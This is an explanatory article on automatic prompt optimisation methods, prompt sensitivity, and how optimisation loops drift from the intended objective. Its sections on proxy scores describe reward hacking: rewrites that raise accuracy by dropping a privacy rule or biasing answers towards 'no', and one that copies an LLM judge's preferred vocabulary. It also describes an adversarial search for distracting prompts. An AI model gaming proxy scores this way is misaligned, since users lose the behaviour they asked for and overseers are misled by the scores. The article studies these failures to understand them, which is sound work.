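# Prompt wording as a statement of objectives: how small changes alter model behaviour, and why rewriting by language models can drift

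## Objectives written as prompts, and how a language model rewrites them

A prompt is the written instructions that a person gives to a large language model, a computer program that reads text and produces more text in reply. Part of the prompt may stay the same across conversations. For example, a company that runs a support chatbot writes a system prompt once, and the model receives it before every customer's message. Developers can change the model's behaviour by rewriting the prompt, without retraining the model, so many of them use the prompt to state what they want the model to do.

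Prompt optimisation is the automatic search for a better prompt. Researchers began to hand this search to language models around 2022. In one common form, a second model reads the first model's mistakes, criticises the prompt in plain words and writes a new version, and the process repeats. Writing prompts by hand is slow trial and error, and the results depend on wording in ways that people find hard to predict. Prompt sensitivity is how much a model's behaviour changes when somebody rewords or reformats a prompt without changing its meaning. *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. Google's PaLM 2-L model solved 71.8 per cent of the problems with the prompt "Let's think step by step", 60.5 per cent with "Let's solve the problem together", and 49.4 per cent with a blend of the two, "Let's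 work together to solve this problem step by step".

### What a prompt specifies

Most working prompts contain a task, some constraints and an output format, and they rest on expectations that nobody wrote down. Take a shop that uses a model to answer questions about returns:

> Tell the customer whether the shop will take the item back. Use only the policy text below. Do not repeat the customer's name or address. End with a line that reads "Answer: yes" or "Answer: no".

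The prompt opens with the task, followed by three constraints, the last of which sets the output format. The shop also expects polite replies in the customer's own language, with no invented deadlines, though the prompt includes none of this. The intended objective is everything the prompt writer wants from the model, including these unwritten expectations.

Now suppose the shop has 200 old messages, each with the correct yes or no, and a short script that compares the last line of each reply with the correct answer. The share of matches is an accuracy score. It measures the task and partly measures the format constraint, because a reply without the final line counts as wrong. The other two constraints do not affect the score. A reply that prints the customer's address scores the same as one that leaves it out, and a correct guess based on general knowledge about shops instead of the policy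 text gets full marks.

Such a number is a proxy score, which an optimisation loop tries to raise as a stand-in for the intended objective. Where a script cannot check the outputs, developers often use an LLM judge, a language model that grades them. A judge could check the rule about addresses if somebody put that rule in its prompt. Any proxy score leaves some room for reward hacking, which means raising the score in a way that does not serve the intended objective. If the answer to 140 of the 200 old messages is no, a prompt that adds "when in doubt, answer no" may well score higher, but the shop would turn away customers who had a right to return their goods.

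### The search problem

Lee, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Compound AI Systems Optimization*, a survey of the field, state the goal as the highest average score over a set of training tasks. For a single prompt p it reads:

p̂ = argmaxₚ (1/N) · Σᵢ s( M(p, xᵢ), mᵢ )

Here xᵢ is one of N tasks. M is the task model, which carries out the task under prompt p, and M(p, xᵢ) is its output. mᵢ is whatever the scorer needs to grade that output, such as the correct answer, and s is the proxy score for one task. The expression selects the prompt with the highest average score. For the shop, N is 200, and s is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The intended objective enters the formula only through s and mᵢ, which is why there is a separate theory of the gap between that objective and the proxy score.

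*Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues, 2022) uses nearly the same formula, but replaces the average score over a fixed sample with the expected score over all the tasks that might come up. A prompt can do well on 200 particular messages by fitting their quirks, so careful experimenters keep a held-out test set that they use only for the final measurement, not for feedback or choosing prompts. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) adds a budget of at most B rollouts, where a rollout is one run of the task model, or of the system containing it, with a candidate prompt.

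Nobody can solve this problem exactly, for reasons Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues (2024) give in *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs*. A prompt can be any string of text, and the optimiser they consider has no access to the model's internals, so it cannot calculate which change would help. Developers also tend to have few examples and little money for model calls. When a system chains several calls, the score measures only the final output and doesn't directly show which call went wrong.

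### The basic loop

The published methods differ a good deal, but most are variations on one loop. The loop starts with a prompt, which papers often call the seed and which may be only a sentence or two long.

1. Run the task model under the current prompt on a small batch of examples, and keep its outputs.
2. Score each output.
3. Show the outputs and scores to a language model and ask what is wrong with the prompt. The written criticism that comes back is textual feedback.
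4. Give the prompt and the feedback to the optimizer model, which rewrites the prompt. The same model often does this job and the previous one.
5. Test the new version, then keep it or throw it away, and return to step 1.

In the shop's case, the batch might include a message about a worn pair of shoes that the task model wrongly agreed to take back. The feedback might be that the prompt doesn't mention signs of use, and the rewrite would then add a sentence about them.

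Methods vary most in the last three steps. In *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025) classify methods by how they handle feedback and acceptance. In prompt-only rewriting, the optimizer model sees only the existing prompt, while in feedback-driven rewriting it also sees comments on actual outputs. In naive selection, the new prompt replaces the old one at once, while in validated selection the program tests one or more new versions on a validation set and takes the best only if it improves on the current prompt.

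A validation gate accepts a rewritten prompt only if it does no worse than the current one on a separate set of examples. Because the gate compares average scores, it can accept a rewrite that causes regressions, which are cases that the old prompt got right and the new one gets wrong. Suppose the current prompt gets 80 of 100 validation examples right, and a rewrite fixes 12 of the failures but causes 7 regressions. The score rises to 85, so the rewrite passes.

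### Methods guided by scores

Lee and colleagues divide optimisation methods by whether numbers or written feedback guide them. Three well-known methods use only numbers.

The oldest of the three is APE, short for Automatic Prompt Engineer, which Zhou and colleagues published in November 2022. The program gives a language model a few pairs of inputs and correct outputs and has it generate many candidates for the instruction that links them. It then runs the task model under each candidate and keeps the one with the highest score. To save money, it first scores all the candidates on a small part of the training data, then tests only the promising ones on more examples. The score can be accuracy or the log probability that the task model assigns to the correct answer. Log probability distinguishes bad instructions more finely when none of them yet produces correct answers.

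The model that writes APE's candidates is given only examples, with no earlier prompt to edit and no description of errors. Zhou and colleagues also tried having a model reword the best candidates, but this added little, so they left it off by default. Their results are dated but set the pattern for later work. With InstructGPT, an OpenAI model of the time, APE's instructions equalled or beat human-written ones on all 24 tasks in a benchmark of short language exercises. The interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the scores, was 0.810 for APE and 0.749 for the human prompt writers. On a harder set of tasks from BIG-Bench, APE matched or beat people on 17 of 21.

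In OPRO, a September 2023 method from Yang and colleagues, an optimizer model receives a list of earlier instructions with their training scores, from worst to best, followed by three sample problems and a request for a new instruction that scores as high as possible. At each step the model writes eight new instructions, and the program scores them and adds them to the list, keeping only the best 20 entries in the model's input. Nothing in the input explains why an instruction failed, so the model has only the pattern of scores to guide it. Yang and colleagues stress that OPRO generates new prompts at every step, unlike methods that edit one prompt in response to written criticism. Listing the instructions from worst to best worked better than best to worst or random order, perhaps because the optimizer model is influenced most by the text nearest the end.

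OPRO's results also belong to an earlier generation of models. On GSM8K, a set of maths word problems, with PaLM 2-L as the task model and an instruction-tuned version of it as the optimizer, the best instruction was "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step". It scored 80.2 per cent, against 71.8 for the strongest human-written prompt tested. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 difficult reasoning tasks, Yang and colleagues report gains of up to 50 per cent over human-written prompts. The winning sentences had little in common. On GSM8K, "Break this down" scored 79.9, while a rather florid sentence about numerical command and clear thinking, written by GPT-4 as the optimizer, scored 74.5. Many different texts can evidently score well, and choosing between them by accuracy does not favour the one closest to what the author meant.

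Opsahl-Ong and colleagues published MIPRO in June 2024 for systems that chain several model calls. It searches jointly for the instruction and the worked examples in each call's prompt. It first runs training inputs through the system and saves the records of high-scoring runs, which supply the worked examples. It then asks a proposer model for candidate instructions for each call, giving it summaries of the data and the system's code, along with some of the successful examples.

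The program then uses a statistical model to choose among combinations of instructions and examples. It tries one combination on a small batch, records the score, and updates the model's estimates of how good each choice is, which determine the combination it tries next. This is Bayesian optimisation, a standard technique for cases where each trial costs money and returns a noisy result. At intervals the program tests the leading combination on the whole training set, and it finally returns the one that scored best in these full tests. The scores affect which candidate instructions the program chooses but not how they are worded, a limit that Opsahl-Ong and colleagues acknowledge.

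With Llama-3-8B as the task model and GPT-3.5 as the usual proposer, MIPRO beat the other optimisers on five of seven tasks, by as much as 13 per cent in accuracy. Two of these 2024 results bear on how well a loop can recover an author's intentions. In one task, the correct answer format depended on whether the answer was a person, a date or a place. MIPRO raised the score from 6 to 23.3 per cent, but only from a starting prompt that already stated the rules, since the optimisers could not infer all of them from examples. In another task, a flower-classification prompt accidentally misspelt one class name as "versicolour", and the researchers kept both spellings as separate tests. Before optimisation, the task model scored 32 per cent with the misspelling and 40.9 without it. After MIPRO the scores were 68.7 and 88.6, so optimisation greatly improved the misspelt prompt but left it about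 20 points behind. Later papers cite the same work for a version named MIPROv2.

### Methods guided by written criticism

*Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search* (Pryzant, Iter and colleagues, May 2023) introduced ProTeGi, which follows the basic loop closely. The program runs the current prompt on a batch of 64 training examples and collects the errors. It shows a model the prompt with four of those errors at a time and asks for reasons the prompt could have gone wrong on them. For each reason, it gives the model the reason, the prompt and the errors, and asks for an improved prompt. It then asks for paraphrases of each new prompt, so that the search also covers nearby wordings.

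One such step can turn a single prompt into dozens of candidates. ProTeGi narrows them by beam search, keeping several of the best (four in the experiments) rather than only one. Testing every candidate on all the data would take too much computation, so ProTeGi uses a bandit algorithm, which tries each candidate on a few examples and gives more trials to those that look good or that it has hardly tested.

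Pryzant and colleagues tested ProTeGi on four classification tasks, including detecting hate speech and jailbreaks, which are users' attempts to make an AI system break its own rules. Engineers wrote the starting prompts in one quick pass. With a January 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, ProTeGi improved on the starting prompts by 15.3 per cent on average and by up to 31 per cent. These results are also dated, but one finding anticipates later work. Test performance peaked on all four tasks after about three steps, and Pryzant and colleagues suspected that the prompts had begun to fit the training data too closely or that the search had got stuck.

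ProTeGi criticises one prompt for one model call. *TextGrad* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, posted in June 2024, with a version published in *Nature* in 2025) extended the idea to chains of calls. In the smallest example, a model answers a question under a prompt, and another call evaluates the answer. TextGrad then works backwards from the evaluation in three requests. The first gives a model the answer and its evaluation and asks how the answer should change. The second gives it the prompt, the answer and that advice, and asks how the prompt should change. The third asks for a new prompt that takes the advice into account. In a longer chain, each component receives criticism from every later component that used its output, which requires at most one extra call per link. The developer can also give the optimizer model constraints in ordinary language, for example that the prompt must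 keep asking for a certain final line. Yuksekgonul and colleagues observe that models follow simple constraints but become less reliable when there are many.

For prompt optimisation, TextGrad used GPT-4o to write the feedback and the older, cheaper GPT-3.5 Turbo as the task model. Twelve steps with three training examples each raised accuracy from 77.8 to 91.9 per cent on a counting task and from 72.9 to 81.1 per cent on GSM8K. After every step, the program tested the new prompt on a validation set and adopted it only if it did better than the previous one, a slightly stricter rule than the validation gate described above. TextGrad's best-known result, a rise from 51 to 55 per cent for GPT-4o on a set of hard science questions, came from revising individual answers while leaving the prompt unchanged. All these results are for models from 2024 or earlier.

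GEPA (Genetic-Pareto), which Agrawal and colleagues released in July 2025, gives the optimizer model the most information. The program runs a candidate prompt on a small batch of examples and records the execution trace, which is everything the system wrote, including reasoning, tool calls and intermediate answers. A feedback function returns the score and any text the scoring produced, such as a compiler's error message or a list of the criteria an answer failed. The optimizer model reads the current prompt, the trace and this feedback, then proposes a new prompt for one component of the system. The program first tests the new prompt on the same batch that produced the feedback. If the score improves, the prompt joins a pool of candidates, and the program measures it on a separate set of examples. It uses those results to choose which candidates to develop and which one to return.

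The Pareto part of the name refers to this choice. A program that always builds on the prompt with the best average tends to get stuck refining one idea. GEPA instead records which candidates score highest on each example in the separate set. Suppose prompt A is best on two examples, prompt B on one, and prompt C on none. GEPA drops C and builds on A twice as often as on B, so B's approach stays in use even if its average is lower. On four tasks with the open model Qwen3 8B, this rule improved on the unoptimised system by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 for always building on the best average and 5.1 for a beam search.

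Agrawal and colleagues report average scores over six benchmarks. On Qwen3 8B, the unoptimised system scored 45.2, MIPROv2 47.8 and GEPA 54.9. GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that changes the model's weights instead of the prompt, reached 48.9 after 24,000 rollouts per task, up to 35 times as many as GEPA used. On OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini, the unoptimised system scored 53.0, MIPROv2 58.7, TextGrad 59.1 and GEPA 65.2. But GRPO beat GEPA on competition mathematics with Qwen3 8B, and a variant of GEPA that merges candidates lowered the same model's score on an instruction-following test from 36.9 to 28.2.

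GEPA's rewrites can differ greatly from their starting prompts. One starting prompt, for the second search query in a question-answering system, was a single line that named the inputs and the output. The rewritten version fills most of a page with purposes, lessons and strategies, including an example about the population of the Madeira archipelago in 2011 that looks like a leftover from a training question. A developer who approves such a prompt because of its score adopts many instructions that no person wrote.

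Agrawal and colleagues also inverted GEPA's score so that it searched for prompts that would make the task model fail. The prompt could not contradict the task and had to contain everything needed to solve it. The search produced the original instruction mixed with some trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins, so a person checking the prompt for correct instructions would have found them all. GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on a mathematics competition fell from 76 to 10 per cent, mostly because the model began to end its replies with the literal placeholder from the format rule instead of its answer.

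It is not yet clear whether the elaborate methods are worth their cost. Chen (2026), in *Simplicity Goes Far*, returned to APE's simple method of showing a model some random examples, having it write prompts, and keeping the one that does best on validation data. On GPT-4.1 Mini, this matched GEPA's average over the same six benchmarks with 1,761 rollouts per task instead of 3,936, at about two thirds of the price. The tie comes from a single run, and results differed by task. GEPA led by six points on questions that require several searches and was also ahead on one of the mathematics tests, while the simple method did better at following precise instructions and protecting private information. Written criticism therefore seems to help most on tasks that require long reasoning.

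### The gradient analogy

ProTeGi and TextGrad take their vocabulary from neural network training. A network has numerical parameters θ, and a loss L measures how wrong its output is. The gradient ∂L/∂θ gives the direction in which a small change to the parameters would increase the loss fastest. Training subtracts a small multiple of the gradient from the parameters, θ − α·∂L/∂θ, and repeats. The chain rule of calculus makes this possible in a network with many layers, because the program can calculate the effect of an early parameter by multiplying the effects along the path to the output.

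Pryzant and colleagues apply gradient descent to text in their method, ProTeGi. The written criticism is the gradient, and textual gradients represent "directions in a semantic space that are making the prompt worse". The rewriting step then edits the prompt in the opposite semantic direction by fixing the problems described in the criticism. Yuksekgonul and colleagues add the chain rule and write that "we use differentiation and gradients as a metaphor for textual feedback". Their gradient is advice on how to improve the text, so it points towards a better prompt, whereas ProTeGi's points towards a worse one.

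| Training a neural network | Textual counterpart |
|---|---|
| Parameters θ | The prompt |
| Compute the output ŷ | Run the task model and keep its answer |
| Loss L | A text that evaluates the answer |
| ∂L/∂ŷ | Ask a model how the answer should change to earn a better evaluation |
| ∂L/∂θ, by the chain rule | Ask a model how the prompt should change so that the answer improves in that way |
| New parameters θ − α·∂L/∂θ | Ask a model to rewrite the prompt with this advice |
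| Add up the losses of a batch | Join the pieces of feedback end to end |
| Momentum, which carries over earlier steps | Show the optimizer model earlier versions of the prompt |

The loss can be very simple text. Zhao, Wang and Yang (2025), in *How to Auto-optimize Prompts for Domain Tasks?*, give an example that is one of two sentences, depending on whether the prediction matches the correct answer. The step size α, which controls how far each update moves, has no clear counterpart. Pryzant and colleagues let the model decide how large an edit to make. To test the analogy, Melcer and colleagues state it as the "gradient hypothesis" that textual feedback from a model behaves like a gradient and that the chain rule applies to it.

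### Drift, and two other uses of the word

In rewriting, drift is the movement of a prompt away from its intended objective over successive rewrites, whether or not the proxy score rises. It can begin with a single rewrite. One of ProTeGi's starting prompts was for detecting jailbreak attacks. The task model missed an example in which a user, supposedly for a school project, asked for a list of common child grooming techniques. The textual feedback was that the prompt was "too narrowly focused on detecting jailbreak attacks", though detecting them was its whole purpose. Under the rewritten prompt, the model had to decide whether a message was related to child grooming, which Pryzant and colleagues remark is a new task.

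Another of their examples is subtler. The starting prompt for detecting false political statements asked for "Yes" if a statement was a lie, but a rewrite asked for "Yes" if it was true, which reversed the labels. Selecting prompts by score will probably remove both candidates, because a prompt for the wrong task or with reversed answers gets most labelled examples wrong. It would not protect the shop's rule about names and addresses, because an optimizer model could drop that rule while tidying the prompt and leave the accuracy score unchanged.

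"Drift" can also mean that behaviour changes while the prompt stays the same, because the provider has updated or replaced the model behind the same product name. Experimenters guard against this by using a dated version, as Yuksekgonul and colleagues did with the January 2024 release of GPT-3.5 Turbo.

"Drift" also describes a long conversation that wanders from its topic or in which the model gradually stops following its instructions. In this case, only the length and content of the transcript have changed, while the prompt and model are the same. The three problems can occur together in one product, and a developer can separate them by varying one thing at a time. The developer can isolate the effect of rewriting by running the starting and rewritten prompts on the same dated model, and the effect of the provider's change by running one prompt on two dated versions. To check for drift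 within a conversation, the developer can compare early and late turns under the same prompt and model.

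## Theory: why small edits matter and why repeated edits can miss the goal

A language model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary. With the shop's returns prompt, the decision depends on the single token written after "Answer:", which is likely to be "yes" or "no". Changing the wording anywhere in the prompt can shift the probabilities of those two tokens, even if the meaning stays the same.

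### From wording to probabilities

A model first turns the prompt into lists of numbers. Each layer of the network transforms them into new lists, called hidden states, and the final hidden state determines the probabilities for the next token. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, treat the layers after any chosen point as a function that takes a hidden state h and returns the log probability of a token y.

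Two prompts with the same meaning produce two hidden states, h₀ and h₁. If these are close together, a first-order Taylor expansion, which treats a curved function as a straight line near one point, gives the difference in log probability:

log π(y | h₁) − log π(y | h₀) ≈ ∇log π(y | h₀) · Δh

Here π(y | h) is the probability of token y, and Δh = h₁ − h₀ is the change in the hidden state. The gradient, ∇log π(y | h₀), lists how fast the log probability changes with each number in the hidden state. The dot means multiplying the matching numbers in the two lists and adding up the results. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the size of that sum is at most the product of the two lists' lengths, so Liu and Chu obtain an upper bound:

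|log π(y | h₁) − log π(y | h₀)| ≤ ‖∇log π(y | h₀)‖ · ‖Δh‖

The length ‖·‖ of a list is the square root of the sum of its squares.

Suppose a toy hidden state has two numbers, and the gradient of the log probability of "yes" is (0.6, −0.2). If a rewording moves the hidden state by (−0.3, 0.1), the log probability changes by −0.18 − 0.02 = −0.2, the largest drop the bound allows for a move of that length. If "yes" started at 51 per cent, it falls to about 42, and "no" becomes the more likely answer. If "yes" started at 95 per cent, it falls to about 78, and the answer stays the same. A rewording that moves the hidden state by (0.1, 0.3) moves it just as far, but the two terms cancel and the log probability doesn't change, so the distance between two hidden states limits the effect of a rewording but doesn't determine it.

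Many systems always output the likeliest token, which turns a shift of nine percentage points into a complete reversal. Such flips therefore occur mostly where two answers were nearly tied. *PSF-Med* (2026) examines a medical model that answers questions about images, and links its flips to shifts in the margin between "yes" and "no". The model tended to answer yes to casual questions such as "Does this show a big heart?" and no to formal clinical versions of the same question. Flips can be rare overall. *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that MedGemma-4B flipped on 0.16 per cent of paraphrase pairs in a standard test set. The researchers had to look for questions with a margin close to zero to get enough flip-prone pairs for one of their tests.

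Liu and Chu measured both parts of their bound in eleven models, using 500 questions from each of four multiple-choice datasets and 12 templates with the same meaning. In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance between the hidden states of two prompts with the same meaning grew from almost 0 in the early layers to about 70 in the late ones. The gradient shrank, but not enough to stop the bound from rising. Liu and Chu contrast this with ResNet, an image classifier that brings the hidden states of images in the same class closer together through most of its layers. They argue that language models don't cluster paraphrases in this way, so two paraphrases need not give the same output.

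A high upper bound only allows for a large change, so they also intervened on the models directly. At a chosen layer, they replaced the hidden state for one prompt with the hidden state for its paraphrase and let the computation continue. With Qwen1.5-4B on a set of science questions, the log probability of the correct answer differed between the two wordings by an average of 2.49 without the intervention, a factor of about 12 in probability. Replacing the hidden state a quarter of the way through the network reduced this gap to 1.66, halfway to 1.06, and three quarters of the way to 0.73, or a factor of about two. The gap shrank in all eleven models. Some of the reduction is expected, because a later replacement leaves fewer layers in which the two computations can differ.

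The account has other weak points. A first-order approximation is reliable only for small distances, and 70 may not be small. Liu and Chu scaled the image classifier's vectors to length 1 before comparing them, which caps the distance at 2, but they evidently did not scale the language models' vectors, so part of the growth may just reflect longer vectors in later layers. They acknowledge that they studied one token at a time and ignored higher-order terms, and their largest model had only four billion parameters.

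Their results on types of edit are still useful. In most cases, typing errors moved the hidden states furthest, followed by stray spaces and punctuation, then synonyms. A reader would probably rank these edits in the opposite order, since a synonym at least changes a word. The choice among the 12 templates also explained more of the variation in raw output scores than the choice of question did, except in the two smallest GPT-2 models.

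Changing a prompt's emphasis can also push answers in a particular direction. *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) tested three small models on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, changing only the relation that the prompt emphasised. With Qwen3-4B, emphasising contradiction barely changed overall accuracy, which was 85.8 per cent with a neutral prompt and 86.4 with the edited one. But the model correctly identified 97.0 per cent of the contradictions, up from 80.7, and only 77.8 per cent of the sentences that did follow, down from 87.4.

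### The proxy score and the intended reward

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) formally describes how a score can diverge from the task it is meant to measure. The same definitions apply to retraining a model, picking the best of several outputs and rewriting a prompt.

A policy π(y | x) is the probability that the system gives output y to input x. A new prompt makes a new policy, even though the model is the same. R(x, y) is the intended reward, meaning what the output is really worth, and R̂(x, y) is the proxy reward that the scorer gives it. Their averages over inputs and outputs are:

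J(π) = E[R(x, y)]

Ĵ(π) = E[R̂(x, y)]

Ĵ is the long-run value of the proxy score, and J expresses the intended objective as a single number. Wahi calls true reward an idealisation. In practice, experimenters can only approximate it, for example with separately written tests or expert review.

The sign of over-optimisation, as a loop goes from step t to step t + 1, is that the proxy rises and the true reward falls:

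Ĵ(πₜ₊₁) > Ĵ(πₜ) and J(πₜ₊₁) < J(πₜ)

Suppose the shop's starting prompt gets the yes or no right in 80 of 100 replies, and 76 of those replies also follow every other rule. A rewrite leaves out the rule about names and addresses. Now 85 replies have the right answer, but only 60 of them follow every other rule. The proxy Ĵ has gone up by 5 points, while the true reward J has gone down by 16. Wahi also counts it as reward hacking when a rewrite raises the proxy and leaves the true reward where it was, as happened in a deployed system where a prompt took on the judge's preferred vocabulary.

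In this example, the proxy gap, g(π) = Ĵ(π) − J(π), widens from 4 points to 25. A gap doesn't harm a loop that follows the scorer if the scorer still ranks all outputs correctly. Adding the same bonus to every output, for example, creates a gap equal to the bonus but leaves the ranking unchanged. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) defines a misspecified reward as one that fails to preserve the true order of preference among outputs. If the shop cares more about privacy than about one return, the scorer gets the order wrong whenever it ranks a correct answer that reveals an address above a wrong answer that doesn't.

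### Limits on words and limits on behaviour

An obvious precaution is to keep each rewrite close to the old prompt. Wahi separates limits on the text, such as a maximum number of edits, from limits on behaviour. The behavioural measure is the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the new policy π and the starting policy π₀:

d(π, π₀) = Eₓ[ Σᵧ π(y | x) · log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) ]

This is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as the new one favours outputs that the old one made unlikely. If the scorer's error, R̂ − R, always lies within a range of width M, then:

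|g(π) − g(π₀)| ≤ M · √(d/2)

When both rewards run from 0 to 1, M is at most 2, so a divergence of 0.02 can change the proxy gap by at most 0.2. This limit is loose, and it doesn't guarantee that the new prompt is any better. But developers can in principle control the divergence, and keeping it small limits the damage that a faulty scorer can do.

A limit on edited words offers no such guarantee, because no formula converts the number of edited words into divergence. The prompt optimiser in *POaaS* (2026) accepts an edit only if the new text is within a set distance of the original on a measure of text similarity, a limit the paper calls a "drift bound". Deleting "not" from the shop's "Do not repeat the customer's name or address" would reverse the instruction yet satisfy almost any such limit, while a long paragraph of encouragement might exceed the limit without changing the model's behaviour.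 The hidden-state measurements also cast doubt on such limits, because a single mistyped letter often moved the model's internal state further than a new word did.

Small permitted steps can also add up. Wahi points out that a cap on each round's edits does not cap the total, and the same is true of limits on behaviour. *MMLA* (2026), a design for systems that learn through memory, includes a theorem that if each of K updates changes behaviour by a KL divergence of at most κ, the probability of any given outcome can change by at most K · √(κ/2) overall. With κ = 0.02, each update allows a change of 0.1, so after ten updates the limit reaches 1 and no longer rules out a complete change in behaviour. The theorem also applies to one input history at a time, so small changes on the tested inputs don't guarantee small changes on others.

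The prompt that changes behaviour more is not necessarily the more dangerous one, even where developers can measure divergence. Wahi shows this with a system that has three possible outputs, all worthless, and initially produces each a third of the time. The scorer wrongly gives 1 point to output 2 and none to the others.

| Policy | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Divergence from start | Proxy gap |
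|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0 | 0.333 |
| A | 0.700 | 0.150 | 0.150 | 0.280 | 0.150 |
| B | 0.333 | 0.400 | 0.267 | 0.013 | 0.400 |

Policy A is about 20 times as far from the start as policy B, but its proxy gap is smaller because it moved away from the scorer's mistake, while policy B moved a short way towards it. For the toy hidden state, too, the direction of the move mattered as much as its length.

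This example has no true reward to lose. Wahi adds a simulation that does, with five possible outputs, and compares picking the best of n samples with a restricted method that stands in for prompt rewriting and can tilt the output probabilities only to a limited extent. In one version, the scorer overrates two rare outputs. The restricted method raises the true reward from 0.31 to 0.60. Best-of-n selection raises it to 0.68 at first, but as n grows, it picks the worst of the rare outputs more often and the true reward falls towards 0.10. In another version, the scorer overrates the most common output, which is worthless, and the restricted method reduces the true reward to 0.04 while raising the proxy to 0.87. Wahi notes that real prompts needn't tilt probabilities in this way, but the simulation shows that limiting how far a method can tilt them doesn't protect against a scoring error it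 can exploit within that limit.

### Selection noise

So far Ĵ has been an exact average. A real loop estimates it from a limited number of examples and keeps the prompt with the highest estimate, which introduces an error even if the scorer is perfect.

Suppose an optimizer model writes 20 candidate prompts, all with a true accuracy of 70 per cent, and the program scores each on 50 validation items and keeps the best. The standard error, which is the typical size of the chance deviation in one score, is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 50) ≈ 0.065, or 6.5 points. If the scores are independent and roughly normal, the highest of the 20 will on average be 1.87 standard errors above the mean, at 70 + 1.87 × 6.5, or about 82. This looks like a 12-point gain over a 70 per cent prompt, but the winner would again score about 70 on a fresh test. With 200 validation items, the expected best score falls to 76.

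*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) explains that what statisticians call the winner's curse arises whenever researchers use the same labelled data to choose a prompt and to report its performance, even though the model learns nothing from them.

Most programs score all the candidates on the same items, which reduces the problem. If the 50 items happen to be easy, all 20 scores rise together and no candidate gains an advantage. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, divide the error into a part shared by all candidates and a part specific to each. Only the specific part can give a candidate a lead by luck. If it makes up half the variance in the example, its standard error is 6.5 × √0.5 ≈ 4.6 points and the expected best score is about 79 instead of 82. If all 20 prompts gave identical answers,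 the expected best score would be 70. Half is a realistic share, since in Hu and Tang's runs with Qwen models, 44 to 60 per cent of the noise variance in a candidate's measured gain over the current prompt was specific to that candidate.

Over many rounds, noise can make a rewriting loop lower a prompt's accuracy. Hu and Tang consider a case where all rewrites are equally good but slightly worse than the current prompt, and the program draws fresh validation items every round. Some rewrites will still score better by luck, and the program will accept them. If each accepted rewrite lowers true accuracy by 1 point and the program accepts one in 60 per cent of rounds, accuracy falls by 12 points in 20 rounds, even though every accepted rewrite is logged as a gain. The assumption that most rewrites do harm is plausible. After the first rewrite of a one-sentence prompt, only 4 to 39 per cent of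 the rewrites in their runs improved on the prompt they started from.

Most loops, however, reuse the same validation items, so a prompt that won through luck keeps its lucky score, and later candidates have to beat it. Hu and Tang call this lock-in. It may block harmful rewrites, but it may also block good ones and leave the loop with a prompt chosen partly by chance. Their early runs with reused items showed a loss of accuracy that did not recur in a larger, pre-registered study. The loops' own scores still overstated their accuracy, by 13 to 20 points with 16 items.

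More validation data would reduce this error, but it would not correct a scorer that ignores some of the shop's rules.

### Whether drift has to keep growing

Drift may have a limit even if each rewrite can lose something. The most developed arguments about this concern drift in long conversations. *Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) argues that conversational drift can slow but never reverse. When a user corrects the model, the uncorrected text stays in the transcript and can keep influencing later replies.

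Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, come to a different conclusion. They define drift at turn t as Dₜ, the KL divergence between the token probabilities of the model under test and those of a reference model, GPT-4.1. They describe its course with a recurrence, a rule that gives each value from the one before:

Dₜ₊₁ = Dₜ + gₜ(Dₜ) + ηₜ − δₜ

The term gₜ(Dₜ) (unrelated to the proxy gap) is a systematic push that depends on how large the drift already is. ηₜ is a random disturbance no larger than ε, and δₜ is the effect of a correction, such as a reminder of the goal. If the push turns negative when drift is high, drift tends to return to a level D*, at which the average change is zero. Dongre and colleagues then assume that each turn multiplies the distance from D* by some factor λ below 1, apart from noise and corrections, and derive a bound:

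|Dₜ − D*| ≤ λᵗ · |D₀ − D*| + (ε − δ̄) / (1 − λ)

Here δ̄ is the average correction. With λ = 0.5, ε = 1 and no reminders, a conversation that starts 8 units from D* is at most 3 units away after three turns, and this upper bound then falls towards 2.

The result depends on assuming that λ is below 1, which is close to assuming that drift settles. The bound also cannot be literally true when reminders outweigh the noise, because its right-hand side eventually becomes negative. Dongre and colleagues offer the bound as an aid to interpretation, so the evidence has to come from their experiments.

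In one experiment, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2 7B repeatedly rewrote a passage as exactly three bullet points in an academic tone, while requests for a chattier style grew stronger each turn. Over eight turns, divergence from GPT-4.1 fluctuated around a different level for each model and did not keep rising. In the other experiment, the same models played customers with fixed goals in simulated shopping and airline conversations. Divergence again stayed within a band. Reminders at turns 4 and 7 lowered average divergence by 6 to 12 per cent, and an LLM judge's ratings rose from 2.7–2.9 out of 5 to 3.3–3.4.

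These results are evidence against rapid, runaway drift, though eight turns are too few to rule out slow growth. The evidence for a restoring force is weaker. Dongre and colleagues plotted the change in drift at each turn against its current level and fitted a straight line. They interpreted the negative slopes, most of them near −1, as a sign of such a force. But the slope would also be about −1 if drift varied randomly around a fixed average, because a lower value would usually follow a high one. For Llama 3.1 8B with reminders, the slope was −2.44, which, taken literally, would make each swing larger than the last. The estimated level for Llama 3.1 70B also rose slightly with reminders, from 14.8 to 15.7, instead of falling.

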